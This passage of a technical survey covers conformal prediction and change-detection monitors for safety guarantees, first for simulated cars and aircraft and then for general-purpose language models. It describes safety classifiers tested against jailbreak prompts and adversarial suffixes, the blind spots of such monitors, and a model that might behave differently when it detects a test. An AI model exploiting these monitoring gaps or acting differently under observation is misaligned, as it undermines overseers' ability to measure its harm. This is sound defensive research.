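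Large constant steps followed the changes quickly but fluctuated even when nothing changed. Small or shrinking steps were stable but lagged, most clearly after the sudden jumps. The best step size for ACI differed between streams, and nobody could have known it in advance. DriftOCP's regret in each stream was comparable to that of ACI with the best step size. All the simulated data were independent and every outcome arrived immediately, so the results may not carry over to neighbouring camera frames.

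### An adaptive safety monitor for simulated cars

Lin and colleagues apply ACI directly to safety because unusual inputs do not always lead to unsafe behaviour. They showed this with a simulated pole on a cart, varying gravity and the pole's length and mass. They ran 100 simulations of up to 20 steps for each setting. The controller coped well with different masses but did worse under stronger gravity and at certain pole lengths. An alarm for unusual inputs would have stopped many runs that were going well.

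Their monitor therefore predicts the safety margin, which is how far the system will stay from its safety limits.

1. From the last five positions, a neural network predicts the next five.
2. The monitor calculates the smallest predicted distance to any obstacle and subtracts the required distance.
3. ACI, with α = 0.1 and η = 0.005, sets an allowance for how much the network may overestimate this margin.
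4. The monitor raises an alarm if the predicted margin is smaller than the allowance.
5. It stores cases with large errors. Engineers later train additional networks on them, and the monitor chooses the network that best fits the current movement.

The first test used a simulated small-scale car that steered around a square of corridors 1.5 metres wide, guided by 21 laser distance readings. Lin and colleagues removed some of the readings or added noise to them. The second test used a race car whose controller was trained with one other vehicle on the track and tested with up to five. In the table, recall is the share of safety violations that the monitor predicted, and precision is the share of alarms that were correct.

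| Condition | Recall, fixed calibration | Recall, ACI | Recall, ACI with retraining | Precision, fixed calibration | Precision, ACI | Precision, ACI with retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five laser readings missing | 56% | 56% | 94% | 85% | 92% | 76% |
| Strongest noise | 90% | 96% | 98% | 79% | 61% | 79% |
| Up to five other vehicles | 90% | 97% | 98% | 67% | 54% | 59% |

With retraining, warnings came an average of 4.8 to 4.9 steps ahead, out of a possible five. Fixed calibration covered only 72% of outcomes under the strongest noise and 64% with five other vehicles, while ACI's coverage stayed within its theoretical limits.

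When readings were missing, average coverage was a poor guide to safety. Fixed calibration already covered 88% of outcomes, so ACI had almost nothing to correct, yet both methods failed to predict 44% of violations. The trajectory network made its worst predictions at the corners, but good predictions on the straights kept the average high. Retraining raised recall to 94%, but the car first had to drive with the fault to produce the training data.

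Runs of the small car lasted at most 200 steps. Over that length, a run without alarms is guaranteed to meet the car's safety condition at least 79.5% of the time on average, rather than 90%. The monitor also received the exact positions of the car and all obstacles, so the tests don't cover perception errors.

Lin and colleagues also report that robust conformal prediction, which adds a margin for a limited shift, covered only 41% of outcomes in the corridors under unchanged conditions, while fixed calibration covered 92%. The lower coverage is hard to explain, because a margin computed from the same calibration scores can only widen the region. They object more convincingly that the estimated distance between calibration and test scores was 0.14 even without a deliberate shift, which is more than the method can allow for at α = 0.1.

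### Deciding which approach fits

| Question | Favours stopping | Favours adapting |
|---|---|---|
| When do true outcomes arrive? | Late, or for few cases | Within a few cases, for nearly all of them |
| Is there a safe stopping state? | Yes, and the system can reach it in time | No |
| What does a needless stop cost? | Little compared with a miss | More than many misses |
| How do conditions change? | Suddenly and by a large amount | Gradually or often |
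| Can failures be averaged over time? | No, a single one may be fatal | Yes, their costs simply add up |

The last question outweighs the others, because a correct average is no defence against a single fatal failure.

Adapting works best for problems like the power company's forecast. The true demand is known within hours, and each miss uses a limited amount of reserve power. The forecasts also can't stop, so halting them each time the seasons change would make no sense. ACI handles slow drift well. Suppose the miss rate of a fixed region would double from 10% to 20% over 5,000 cases. Without an alarm, the fixed region would have about 250 extra misses. ACI only needs to lower its level from 0.1 to 0.05, which takes about 10 extra misses.

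Stopping works best when someone knocks the camera bracket so badly that every region misses. ACI's region covers the whole road only after 23 misses in a row, and the planner then has to stop anyway because it has no road left to use. The betting detector triples its wealth with each miss, so it passes 10,000 and raises the alarm after nine. Any of those misses could kill someone, so the earlier stop is clearly better if the car can pull over safely.

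Many systems can use both, with ACI for small drifts and an alarm for large changes. But the adaptation can keep the alarm from detecting a change. If the detector counts misses of the adapted regions, the miss rate's rise to 30% fades before enough evidence accumulates. With η = 0.005, the bettor's typical wealth peaks at about 43, far below the 10,000 needed for an alarm. The detector should instead count how often the error exceeds the original 0.8 metres, which keeps its delay at about 60 cases. Engineers can also raise an alarm whenever a region's radius exceeds the largest at which the planner still works.

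## Responding to an alarm and restoring the guarantee

After an alarm, engineers no longer have grounds for claiming 90% coverage. To restore the claim, they need to do the following.

1. Withdraw the claim and switch to the fallback.
2. Find the cause.
3. Estimate when the change happened.
4. Collect new calibration data.
5. Recompute the threshold.
6. Restart the monitor with the new data as its reference.

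After an alarm, the planner must stop relying on the regions without waiting for a diagnosis, even though the alarm may be false. The fallback must not use the regions either. The cause determines how many cars are affected. A bent bracket affects one car, while a faulty software update affects every car that received it.

### Finding the cause

Hindy, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales*, diagnose shifts by running several monitors at once, each using the recency test of Luo and colleagues. One monitor receives camera images and another receives the system's outputs. For an aircraft that steers along a runway by camera, a degraded sensor makes the images grainy but should leave the outputs much as they were. A new airport changes both, because the runway has a different width and the aircraft follows different paths. Each monitor has a false-alarm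 limit of 1%, so the probability that either of the two raises a false alarm is at most 2%.

In a flight simulator, the monitors identified sensor noise after 14.9 samples on average and a new airport after 21.7, over 100 trials. Conformal test martingales took 38.1 and 62.8. Hindy and colleagues also tested the monitors on a robot that floats over a granite table to imitate weightlessness. The monitors took 23.5 steps to detect sensor noise and 18.2 to detect a new starting position, compared with 31.9 and 58.3 for the martingales. There were no false alarms in either experiment.

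The diagnosis depends on which monitor raises its alarm first. In another simulation, noise triggered the image monitor after 15.5 samples and the output monitor after 26.2, because noisy images eventually altered the outputs too. The correct monitor always raised the first alarm for noise and for new airports. A third monitor, designed to detect changes in brightness, raised the first alarm in 89% of those changes.

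Hindy and colleagues also measured how much a correct diagnosis helps. The right response is to replace the sensor if the cause is noise, and to retrain the model with more weight on recent data if the cause is a new airport. The table gives the mean squared error of the predicted position and heading.

| Shift | Before the shift | No response | Retraining with equal weights | Response to the wrong cause | Response to the right cause |
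|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | 0.17 | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| New airport | 0.17 | 0.77 | 0.43 | 0.76 | 0.23 |

In longer simulations, the aircraft never crashed when engineers responded to alarms in this way. With maintenance at fixed intervals, it crashed an average of 3.5 to 5.6 times per 1,000 iterations.

These experiments included only faults that the designers had anticipated. The monitors also don't use true outcomes, such as pedestrians' true positions. Without those positions, they can't distinguish a car camera that has turned sideways from a real change in where pedestrians stand, because both can move all the predicted positions to one side.

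### Dating the change

The date of the change determines which earlier outputs need checking and which recordings still represent the old distribution. CUSUM's last restart estimates this date but gives no margin of error. Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Distribution-free changepoint localization after sequential change detection*, present a method that works with any detector and calculates a set of plausible dates. It tests each case up to the alarm as the possible first case from the new distribution.

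1. Starting at t, rank each case among those since t, and bet that these cases are not exchangeable. If the change came after t, this stretch mixes old and new cases, so the wealth tends to grow.
2. Do the same backwards through the cases before t. If the change came before t, this stretch is the mixed one.
3. Keep t unless either wealth exceeds 20/r_t, where r_t is the probability that the detector would reach case t without an alarm if nothing changed.

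If the alarm came after the change, the set contains the true date with probability at least 90%. The detector reaches the true date without an alarm with probability r_t. By Ville's inequality, each wealth for that date exceeds 20/r_t with probability at most r_t/20. Dividing this bound by r_t gives an error probability of at most 1/20 in each direction, given that the alarm came after the change. For detectors based on conformal ranks, the run length without a change does not depend on P, so engineers can find r_t by simulating random numbers.

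The guarantee must be conditional on the alarm coming after the change, because after a false alarm there is no change to locate. With a finite average run length, a late enough change almost always comes after a false alarm. *Post-detection inference for sequential changepoint localization* (Saha and Ramdas, 2025) showed that no method can then guarantee coverage without the condition. In the earlier fleet example, operators faced about 36 false alarms for every real change, so about 36 of every 37 such sets would give dates for a change that had not happened. With a lifetime false-alarm limit of δ = 1%, the 90% conditional guarantee becomes an unconditional guarantee of 0.9 × 0.99, or 89.1%.

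Saha and Ramdas tried the method on a stream of handwritten digits that switched from threes to sevens at image 400. The confidence set for the change ran from image 395 to image 400. When the stream instead switched from 80% threes and 20% sevens to 20% threes and 80% sevens, the set ran from 396 to 407. They also tried a bottling line that switched from white wine to red at bottle 400. The test for later changes alone showed with 90% confidence that the first 386 bottles were white, so a winery could release those. These are single runs, but they show that the sets can be narrow enough to use.

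The method assumes exchangeable data on each side of a single change, so it does not suit gradual changes such as dirt building up on a lens. *ARC* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) builds similar sets for a window of fixed length. It confirms that the theory does not cover trends and that correlated data invalidate the exact guarantee. Shuffling whole blocks of data restores the guarantee only approximately.

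### Collecting new calibration data

The new threshold is finite only if its rank ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ is at most n, which requires n to be at least 1/α − 1. For α = 10%, the minimum is nine cases, which is rarely enough in practice. Coverage follows a Beta distribution, so one in ten thresholds calibrated on nine cases covers less than 77% of new cases.

Showing that the failure rate is low takes more data. If the true rate were α, the chance of no failures in n independent cases would be (1−α)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below α, engineers need this chance to be at most 5%. The last column of the table gives the number of cases needed if one failure occurs.

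| Permitted failure rate | Cases for a finite threshold | Cases for 95% confidence, no failures | Cases for 95% confidence, one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 | 46 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

Even a system that meets the required failure rate may not pass such a test. If the true failure rate is 0.05%, half the permitted 0.1%, the chance of no failures in 2,995 cases is only 22%.

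While the car is out of service, a safety driver can drive it normally while the perception model runs in the background and a better sensor records pedestrians' true positions. At 100 independent pedestrians per hour, collecting 2,995 cases takes about 30 hours. Other cars in the fleet can help collect cases if the cause affects them all, but not if it is limited to one car, such as a bent bracket. Test tracks and parked cars can also supply cases, though their mix of distances and movements may differ from that on the road.

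A car in a restricted mode can also collect data, but its lower speed changes the data it collects. The new threshold can change the data too, because larger discs make the planner drive differently. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) addresses this problem for groups of robots by comparing the scores under the old and new margins, given the same random events, and making the threshold robust to the difference.

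### Why the alarm data are not a fair sample

Engineers already have some cases from the new distribution, recorded between the change and the alarm, but the alarm rule affects how many of them are misses. For example, the betting detector multiplies its wealth by 3 after a miss and by 0.78 after a hit, restarts whenever its wealth falls below 1, and raises an alarm at 10,000. The last case before the alarm is always a miss, because only a miss increases the detector's wealth. If the alarm comes 20 cases after the last restart, 11 of them must be misses (55%). If it comes after 100 cases, 26 must be misses (26%). These figures are the same whether the true miss rate is 30%, 50% or still 10%.

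A threshold calibrated on these cases would tend to be too large after a quick alarm and too small after a slow one. Saha and Ramdas suggest recalibrating on the cases that almost certainly came after the change. Those cases come from the new distribution, but the alarm rule has still selected them. Saha and Ramdas acknowledge that conditioning on the alarm time destroys exchangeability.

The simplest solution is to discard all cases up to the alarm. If cases are independent, those after the alarm are a fair sample, because the alarm did not depend on them. In this example, this wastes about 60 cases, far fewer than the 999 needed for a 0.1% failure rate.

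Correcting for the selection makes sense when cases are scarce, as with near-collisions. The earlier work by Saha and Ramdas estimates the size of a change with confidence sets that remain valid after an alarm, but only for parametric families of distributions. These sets can help engineers judge how serious a change is, but they do not make the alarm data a valid calibration sample.

### Reweighting the old calibration data

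If only the mix of inputs has changed, engineers may not need new true positions. Weighted conformal prediction, which Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues introduced in 2019, makes the old calibration sample resemble the new inputs. Let w(x) be the density of input x under the new distribution divided by its density under the old one. For a new input x, calibration case i receives the weight

w(x_i) / (w(x_1) + … + w(x_n) + w(x)).

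The threshold is the smallest calibration score for which the weights of all scores up to it add up to at least 1 − α. The new case also has a weight, which is w(x) divided by the sum of w over the calibration cases and the new case. If this weight exceeds α, the calibration weights add up to less than 1 − α, so no finite threshold exists and the region covers the whole road.

In the earlier example, one calibration case in ten was dark and coverage fell to 78% when half of the new cases were dark. Each dark case now receives a relative weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and each daylight case 0.5/0.9 = 0.56. This restores 90% coverage on average, but at the cost of a noisier threshold. The usual measure of this cost is the effective sample size,

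n_eff = (w(x_1) + … + w(x_n))² / (w(x_1)² + … + w(x_n)²).

For 1,000 calibration cases it is 360. If all new cases are dark, it is 100, because only the dark cases count.

The effective sample size, n_eff, shrinks quickly as the overlap between old and new inputs decreases. If a normally distributed input moves by μ standard deviations, n_eff is roughly n × exp(−μ²). A sample of 1,000 is then worth 368 cases for μ = 1, 18 for μ = 2 and less than one for μ = 3. Small shifts in many features add up, so a hundred independent features that each move by 0.3 standard deviations have the same effect as one feature that moves by 3. This is a serious problem for image and text embeddings, which have many dimensions.

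With correct weights, the regions become infinite when the method cannot work, so the failure is visible, but estimated weights can hide it. If the calibration sample contains no fog, the correct weight for a foggy image is infinite, but a classifier trained to tell old images from new ones may still give a finite value. The threshold then looks normal even though the guarantee no longer holds. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) uses such a classifier after an alarm, caps the weights, and describes the result as a heuristic without the finite-sample guarantee. In its tests, the calibration examples were all harmless and the later ones all harmful, so the labels changed as well as the inputs.

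The method also assumes the relation between input and outcome has not changed. After the camera turns sideways, the images look ordinary, so all the weights stay near 1 and the threshold hardly moves.

### Separating shifts that reweighting can absorb

WATCH, by Prinster and colleagues, tests whether reweighting has worked. It runs two conformal test martingales, one on the inputs and one on the nonconformity scores. When the input martingale detects a change, WATCH freezes the calibration set and trains a classifier to estimate the weights, updating them after each case. The score martingale then uses weighted ranks. If the weights are right and the relation between input and outcome is unchanged, these ranks are uniform and independent, so Ville's inequality limits false alarms as before.

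| Input monitor | Score monitor | Diagnosis | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | No alarm | A change in inputs that reweighting can absorb | Keep running with the reweighted regions |
| Alarm | Alarm | A change in inputs too large for reweighting | Collect new data and retrain |
| No alarm | Alarm | A change in the relation between input and outcome | Repair the sensor, or collect new data and retrain |

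The diagnosis can be wrong when both kinds of change happen together. For example, snow that alters both the images and the way people walk would look like an extreme change in inputs. The score monitor can also raise an alarm because the estimated weights are inaccurate. It needs true outcomes throughout.

Prinster and colleagues first tested WATCH on harmless changes in inputs, using data on medical spending, superconductors and bicycle hire. Coverage stayed at or above 90%, yet the standard martingale raised needless alarms on all three datasets. WATCH avoided them and made its intervals narrower. When the relation between input and outcome changed, WATCH raised an alarm after 121 to 183 cases on average, about as quickly as the standard martingale, while Podkopaev and Ramdas's tests of the miss rate took 514 to 985 cases.

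The results on corrupted images are more mixed. WATCH raised about a third as many unnecessary alarms as the standard martingale and detected severe corruption faster. Prinster and colleagues state that it also missed fewer shifts, but their figures show this only for the stronger corruptions of CIFAR-10 photographs. On mildly corrupted photographs, WATCH missed 6.6 shifts on average, compared with 5.9 for the standard martingale. On handwritten digits, it missed 2.9, compared with 2.4.

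### Announced changes

Engineers know the date of a software update in advance, so they should compute a new threshold before release rather than wait for an alarm. They can do this by running the new version on recorded images with known true positions. Recordings cannot show how the new version will change the car's driving, so engineers still need to check the new threshold on the road.

*Announced Breaks Separate Conformal Reliability from Frequency Calibration* (Li, 2026) studies announced changes, specifically market reforms and central bank decisions. When Australia's electricity market moved to five-minute settlement in 2021, a fixed 90% interval covered only 51.5% of the next 400 days. One remedy is to discard all old scores on the announced date. After n new independent scores, the expected gap between true coverage and 90% shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, and Li proves that no method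 can improve on this rate in the worst case.

Restarting the calibration helps only if the change is large. At the 50th forecast after a simulated shift of five standard deviations, the average gap from 90% coverage was 3.5 percentage points for the restarted threshold and 5.2 for the best of five adaptive methods. When nothing changed, the gap was 3.6 points for the restarted threshold and 1.7 for one of the adaptive methods. Li also restarted the calibration after each of 38 interest-rate decisions by the US central bank. Ten days after a decision, the restarted threshold's gap averaged 12.8 points, compared with 6.8 to 8.8 for the adaptive methods.

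A car manufacturer might discard the calibration sample after replacing the perception network but keep it after changing the colour of a dashboard icon. For updates between these extremes, engineers can test the old threshold on new cases before deciding whether to keep the sample.

### Repeated recalibration and continuing change

Each recalibration is another chance to accept a bad threshold. If engineers use 95% confidence each time and the samples are independent, the chance of at least one error in ten recalibrations can reach 40%. To keep the total below 5% however often they recalibrate, they can allow the j-th attempt an error probability of 5%/(j(j+1)). To show that the failure rate is below 0.1%, the first attempt then needs about 3,700 failure-free cases and the tenth about 7,700. Failed attempts must count too, because a team that repeats a test until it passes will eventually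 pass by luck. If a monitor has a lifetime false-alarm limit, engineers must similarly divide that limit among its restarts.

The new distribution may also keep changing while engineers collect data. Suppose the score distribution drifts by a total variation distance of 0.0001 per case, always in the same direction. After 999 cases, the distributions of the calibration scores differ from that of the next score by about 0.05 on average, so coverage could be about 5 percentage points too low. If the permitted failure rate is 0.1%, a drift of 0.000002 per case over the same sample could double the failure rate.

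Li's Australian example may be a case of this. Fifty days after the reform, every method's threshold, even after a restart, still missed the target by at least 45 points when applied to the remaining days. Prices had probably not settled into a new stable distribution.

Before restoring the claim, engineers should test whether the new sample is itself exchangeable. The test should consider every possible starting point, as the drift detector of Liang and colleagues does. It can still miss a slow drift if the sample is small.

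If the drift continues, engineers can give recent scores more weight, an approach that *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) describes for changes that are hard to model. If each case counts 1% less than the one after it, the effective sample size can never exceed 199, however long the car drives. A sample of that size is enough to set a threshold for 90% coverage, but far too small to support a claim of 99.9%. If a system needs the 99.9% guarantee, engineers must either keep the claim withdrawn until conditions settle or limit operation to conditions that have stayed stable.

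## Judging a monitored guarantee for a general-purpose AI model

A general-purpose language model answers questions, writes code and operates software for many kinds of users. Suppose its developer claims that the model's harmful-failure rate on deployment prompts is below r, say 1 in 10,000, and that a monitor will raise an alarm if that changes. A harmful failure is a response that reviewers judge harmful under a written rule. Like the car's 90% guarantee, this claim combines a rate under some distribution P with a promise about a detector, but both parts are harder to support for a language model.

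### Which prompts the rate describes

The car's designers can define P as the pedestrians on a set of routes, but a general-purpose model has no comparable population. People use it for homework, fiction, medical questions and software, and the mix changes whenever a large customer joins or leaves.

The failure rate is an average over the mix of prompts, so it can change even if the model stays the same. Suppose the model fails on 50 in 10,000 prompts about medicine doses and on 0.5 in 10,000 of all others. If 1% of prompts are about doses, the overall rate is about 1 in 10,000. If a hospital chain signs up and that share grows to 3%, the rate roughly doubles. A developer could set a separate limit for each use, but each limit would need its own labelled sample.

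The test prompts may not have come from P. If the developer wrote them to probe known dangers or took them from a public benchmark, they differ from real traffic from the first day of deployment. The same problem arises when a car is calibrated in a simulator.

The remedy is again an acceptance test, run on a random sample of real traffic. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below r = 1 in 10,000, the developer needs about 30,000 independent labelled responses with no failures.

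Labelling real traffic also helps if the model behaves differently when it detects a test. The developer should choose the responses to label at random, after the model has answered, so that the model's behaviour can't depend on which ones reviewers will read. Labelling doesn't help if reviewers fail to recognise the harm, or if the model fails only in circumstances that haven't occurred yet.

Traffic also varies by hour and by user. If office workers dominate the morning and students the evening, a reference sample from one morning would cause false alarms every evening, so the sample should cover whole weeks. Prompts from the same user also tend to be similar. If each user contributes 20 responses and failures by the same user have a correlation of 0.1, the variance of the measured rate is 2.9 times as large as for independent responses. The 30,000 responses then give about as precise an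 estimate as 10,000 independent ones. Taking one response per user avoids this but gives light users as much weight as heavy ones.

### Adapting users, long agent runs and updates

*Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) proposes a framework for this kind of stream. It treats each interaction as a record of the prompt with its context, the response, and any feedback from the user or a tool. The next prompt can depend on all earlier records. The developer computes a score from each record, such as a safety or correctness measure, and looks for a change in the score's distribution given the earlier records.

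Xie argues that exchangeability is hard to justify for a general-purpose model, because users adapt to earlier responses, tools create feedback loops and providers update their models. Xie's discussion paper has no theorems or experiments, so it doesn't establish that any particular detector works under these conditions. It also leaves open how to estimate the score's normal behaviour given the past, which is the hardest step for such a model.

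Bets on losses do not require exchangeability, but they do require the failure probability to stay below the limit at every step, given what has happened before. Users can break this condition by finding a prompt that produces a harmful response and then sending it again or posting it online, which makes another failure much more likely. An alarm would then be correct because the failure rate has risen, even though the model has not changed. The developer has to decide in advance whether the claim covers people who are trying to make the model fail.

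When a model works as an agent, using tools to carry out a long task, the steps within each task depend on each other. A wrong assumption at step 10 can cause errors at the next hundred steps, so those errors are not independent evidence. It is safer to count a whole run as one observation, with a loss of 1 if the run did harm. This leaves far fewer observations, and each takes longer to review. Whole runs also depend on each other if they share a memory or edit the same files.

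Updates can replace the model itself. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) monitored 53 endpoints, the addresses through which providers serve their models. They searched for prompts for which a model's output varied even at the least random setting, because small changes to the model then quickly make one output dominate. After recording 50 reference samples, they took three new samples every 24 hours for 23 days. Eight endpoints changed persistently, meaning their outputs stayed close to the reference for at least four days and then far from it for at least four more.

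Chauvin and colleagues estimate that running this test hourly would cost about half a dollar per endpoint per year. A customer can use it to find out that the calibration sample may describe a different model, but needs new labels to determine whether the new model is more harmful. At 1,000 labelled responses per day, collecting a sample of 30,000 takes a month, so a model that changes every month would be due for replacement just as its acceptance test ended.

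### Labels needed to notice rare failures

Suppose the harmful-failure rate rises from 1 to 2 in 10,000, and the monitor has an average run length of A = 1,000,000 labelled responses. The average evidence in one response is

D = 0.0002 × ln 2 + 0.9998 × ln(0.9998/0.9999) ≈ 0.0000386.

The ln(A)/D formula therefore gives a delay of about 358,000 labelled responses. A CUSUM detector with the simple threshold of ln(1,000,000) would take nearly that long.

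However, the formula poorly approximates the best detectors' performance when failures are this rare, because 1,000,000 responses contain only about 100 failures at the old rate. By Siegmund's approximation, a CUSUM detector with an exact threshold needs about 67,000 responses. The Shiryaev–Roberts sum needs roughly 80,000 with the simple threshold A. The table compares the formula with the exact CUSUM threshold for A = 1,000,000, assuming independent responses.

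| Rise in the failure rate | Labelled responses, ln(A)/D | Labelled responses, CUSUM with exact threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1% to 2% | 3,500 | 1,800 |
| 1 to 2 in 1,000 | 36,000 | 12,000 |
| 1 to 2 in 10,000 | 358,000 | 67,000 |
| 1 to 10 in 10,000 | 9,800 | 4,000 |

Even by the smaller figure, detecting a doubling in the rate of harmful failures from 1 in 10,000 takes about 67,000 labels. If reviewers label 1,000 responses per day, the alarm takes more than two months, during which a service that gives a million responses per day would produce about 6,700 extra harmful failures. If the observations are agent runs that each take half an hour to review, labelling that many would take one person about 17 years of full-time work.

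Labelling errors make a change even harder to detect. Suppose reviewers wrongly judge 1 harmless response in 1,000 to be harmful. When the true rate doubles from 1 to 2 in 10,000, the measured rate rises only from about 11 to 12 in 10,000. The evidence per response is lower than with error-free labelling by a factor of almost nine.

A developer needs fewer labels if it focuses on responses that are likely to be failures. Suppose an automatic classifier flags 1% of responses, and these include 90% of the harmful failures. The failure rate is then 0.9% among flagged responses, compared with 0.01% overall, and by the same formula, detecting a doubling takes about 3,900 labels instead of 358,000. But reviewers who saw only flagged responses would miss any new kind of failure that the classifier doesn't flag, so some labels must still come from unflagged responses. A developer can also reduce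 human work by using predicted labels, which Zhang and colleagues correct with a random sample of true ones.

### Monitoring a safety classifier without labels

Many services already run a safety classifier, a separate model that scores text for harm. Monitoring its scores requires no human labels. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Jun Wen Leong tested such a monitor on four classifiers. Two are small models with 86 million parameters each, DeBERTa and Text-Moderation. The other two are language models, Llama Guard 3 with 8 billion parameters and ShieldGemma with 9 billion.

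Each stream began with 500 harmless prompts and continued with 300 from one of five other collections. These were paraphrases of harmful prompts, prompts in a mixture of languages, harmful passages inside long harmless texts, publicly known jailbreak prompts (which try to bypass a model's safeguards), and harmful prompts ending in a computer-optimised string of characters. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compared the latest 100 or 200 scores with the first 100 or 200. The alarm threshold came from 50 streams of harmless prompts. With 20 random seeds, the design had 4 × 5 × 20 × 2 = 800 cells.

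Leong counted a detection only if the monitor raised an alarm after the change and raised none on a paired stream of harmless prompts. The monitor succeeded in 694 of 800 cells (86.8%). It never missed a change altogether, but in the other 106 cells it raised an alarm too early, raised one on the paired stream, or did both. With the shorter window, successful detections took 39.7 prompts on average. The table gives the delay in prompts, averaged over both window lengths.

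| Classifier | Paraphrases | Mixed languages | Long texts | Jailbreak prompts | Optimised endings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 28 | 32 | 25 | 24 | 37 |
| Text-Moderation | 35 | 33 | 30 | 25 | 25 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 70 | 94 | 47 | 42 | 28 |
| ShieldGemma | 86 | 83 | 44 | 28 | 28 |

No classifier was fastest for every kind of change, so a developer can't tune a monitor with one classifier and assume its delays will be the same with another.

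These short delays came with frequent false alarms, which occurred in 2% to 9.5% of the harmless streams, depending on the classifier (5.6% on average). If false alarms occur at a constant rate, that means at least one per 9,000 prompts, or more than 100 per day for a service that monitors a million prompts daily.

Mixed traffic made the problem worse. Leong assembled 3,768 harmless prompts from safety datasets, general chat, code, creative writing and longer conversations. DeBERTa's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4% on this mixture because each kind of text has its own distribution of scores. Setting the threshold on a representative mixture reduced the rate to 2.6%, but this works only while the mixture stays the same, which brings back the problem of choosing P.

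The experiment also doesn't show that the monitor can detect when a classifier has become less accurate. Leong cautions that the shifted prompts were mostly harmful and the reference prompts harmless, so the benchmark measures detection of a constructed change in scores. Even a classifier that correctly gives harmful prompts high scores would trigger the alarm. Some of the changes also didn't match their names. The software cut every text to 1,000 characters, which removed the harmful passage from two thirds of the long texts before the classifier scored them.

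In a smaller test, Leong found the opposite error using 22 harmful prompts that DeBERTa had wrongly given low scores. The monitor failed to detect them from those scores in 38 of 40 runs, because most of the prompts looked like ordinary harmless traffic. This kind of monitor is therefore least useful when the classifier makes confident mistakes.

The 800 cells also switched completely from one kind of prompt to another. In a simulation where only some of the new prompts came from the shifted distribution, the window test needed a share of 20% to detect the change 80% of the time. CUSUM needed only 4%, and took about 930 prompts to detect the change. But 4% is 400 in 10,000, far above the failure rates in the developer's claim. CUSUM's false-alarm rate on mixed traffic is also uncertain, because it was 100% in one run and about 6% in another.

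After an alarm, Leong tried to restore coverage by reweighting the calibration sample, but this failed for three of the four classifiers. Their embeddings have 768 to 4,096 dimensions, and a simple model could separate the 300 calibration prompts perfectly from the new ones. The model therefore gave every calibration prompt the lowest permitted weight, and because the weights were equal, the reweighting had no effect. A low effective sample size is usually a sign of poor overlap between the calibration and new prompts, but here it was the full 300.

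Compressing the embeddings to 32 dimensions raised coverage on the jailbreak prompts from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma, against a target of 90%. Leong did not test whether compression also helps with the other changes.

### Betting on changes in text

A monitor can also examine the text itself. In Zhou and colleagues' betting method, the bettor repeats these steps as the stream continues.

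1. Represent each past text by an embedding, or by a language model's answers to yes-or-no questions about it.
2. Estimate when the change happened, assuming that there was one.
3. Train a classifier to distinguish the texts after that point from those before it.
4. Bet that the classifier's output for the next text will be higher than its average output on the calibration sample.

The run-length guarantee holds only in the limit of a large calibration sample. It also requires that the texts be independent and that the classifiers come from a family that isn't too flexible. The independence requirement rules out most conversations and agent runs unless the developer treats each one as a single text.

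In simulations, the average run length met its target in every setting except the strictest, which combined a calibration sample of 10 with a target of 10,000.

The test on drafts of doctors' notes involved a real model update to the software used by a hospital's rheumatology department. The vendor disclosed little about the update beyond its date. Zhou and colleagues built streams from 300 notes written in the 60 days before the update and 190 from the 60 days after, and monitored how doctors edited the drafts. Embeddings worked better than questions in this test because the update had changed the whole structure of the notes.

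The questions were more useful for explaining the change. On average across the relevant questions, the share of notes that had unneeded content, or edits removing it, fell from 79% to 60%. Many of the rheumatologists also said the drafts had improved. The monitor therefore responded to an update that probably improved the system. A developer who claims a limit on harmful failures would still have to label responses to find out whether the limit holds.

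The language model that answers the questions also has to stay the same. Zhou and colleagues warn that a change in its answers over time would invalidate the false-alarm guarantee, and that providers may switch versions without notice. A developer would have to use fixed versions of both the monitoring model and the monitored model.

### A claim narrow enough to monitor

The approach works best for a narrow task with a fixed model version, a random sample of human labels and a bounded loss. Suppose a shop uses a language model only to answer questions about refunds. Each day, reviewers label 200 randomly chosen conversations, one per customer, with a loss of 1 if the model gave a wrong answer. The shop promises an error rate of at most 1%. If the error rate rises to 3%, the ln(A)/D formula with A = 10,000 gives a delay of about 700 labels, or three and a half days. With the same A, a false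 alarm occurs every 50 days on average.

Such a guarantee can still hold after planned updates. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (Dubey and Huo, 2026) studies a question-answering service in which a language model scores a fixed list of possible answers using retrieved documents. The service returns a set of answers, and a miss is a set that omits the correct one. The operator may replace the model, the documents or the threshold at any time, subject to three rules.

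1. Choose the new configuration before collecting fresh labelled questions to calibrate it.
2. Give every calibration attempt, including abandoned ones, a share of one total error probability.
3. Fix the threshold, the limit on the miss rate and the stake of the monitoring bet before each new question arrives.

The miss-rate limit comes from the Beta law for the coverage of a single calibration sample. A single betting test bets against the current limit and keeps its wealth when the configuration changes. Dubey and Huo prove that the lifetime false-alarm probability is at most δ, which sets the wealth threshold, plus the total error probability for calibration. The bound holds for any number of updates, even if the operator chooses them in response to earlier results. An alarm is false if every configuration has kept its miss rate within the limit, except where the calibration was wrong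 by chance.

One test of the method replayed questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, with scores from the language model Qwen2.5. The total false-alarm limit was 5%. All 210 runs with a harmful shift raised an alarm within 5,000 questions, and none of the 222 runs with a harmless shift or no shift did. In another test, the operator switched to a weaker model. The miss rate was 8.9% with fresh calibration, below the target of 10%, but 15.4% with calibration on the old model's scores.

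But the limit can be much looser than the target. With 100 calibration questions, a target of 10% gave a limit of 17.5% in the model-switch test. A steady miss rate of 15.4% would stay below that limit and probably never trigger an alarm. With 1,000 questions and the same confidence, the limit would be about 12%. The bettor also starts only once, which can delay detection of late changes.

The guarantee requires a known correct answer for every question the bettor bets on. Dubey and Huo exclude open-ended generation, which is most of what people ask a general-purpose model to do. They also ran their tests on replayed benchmark questions rather than a live service.

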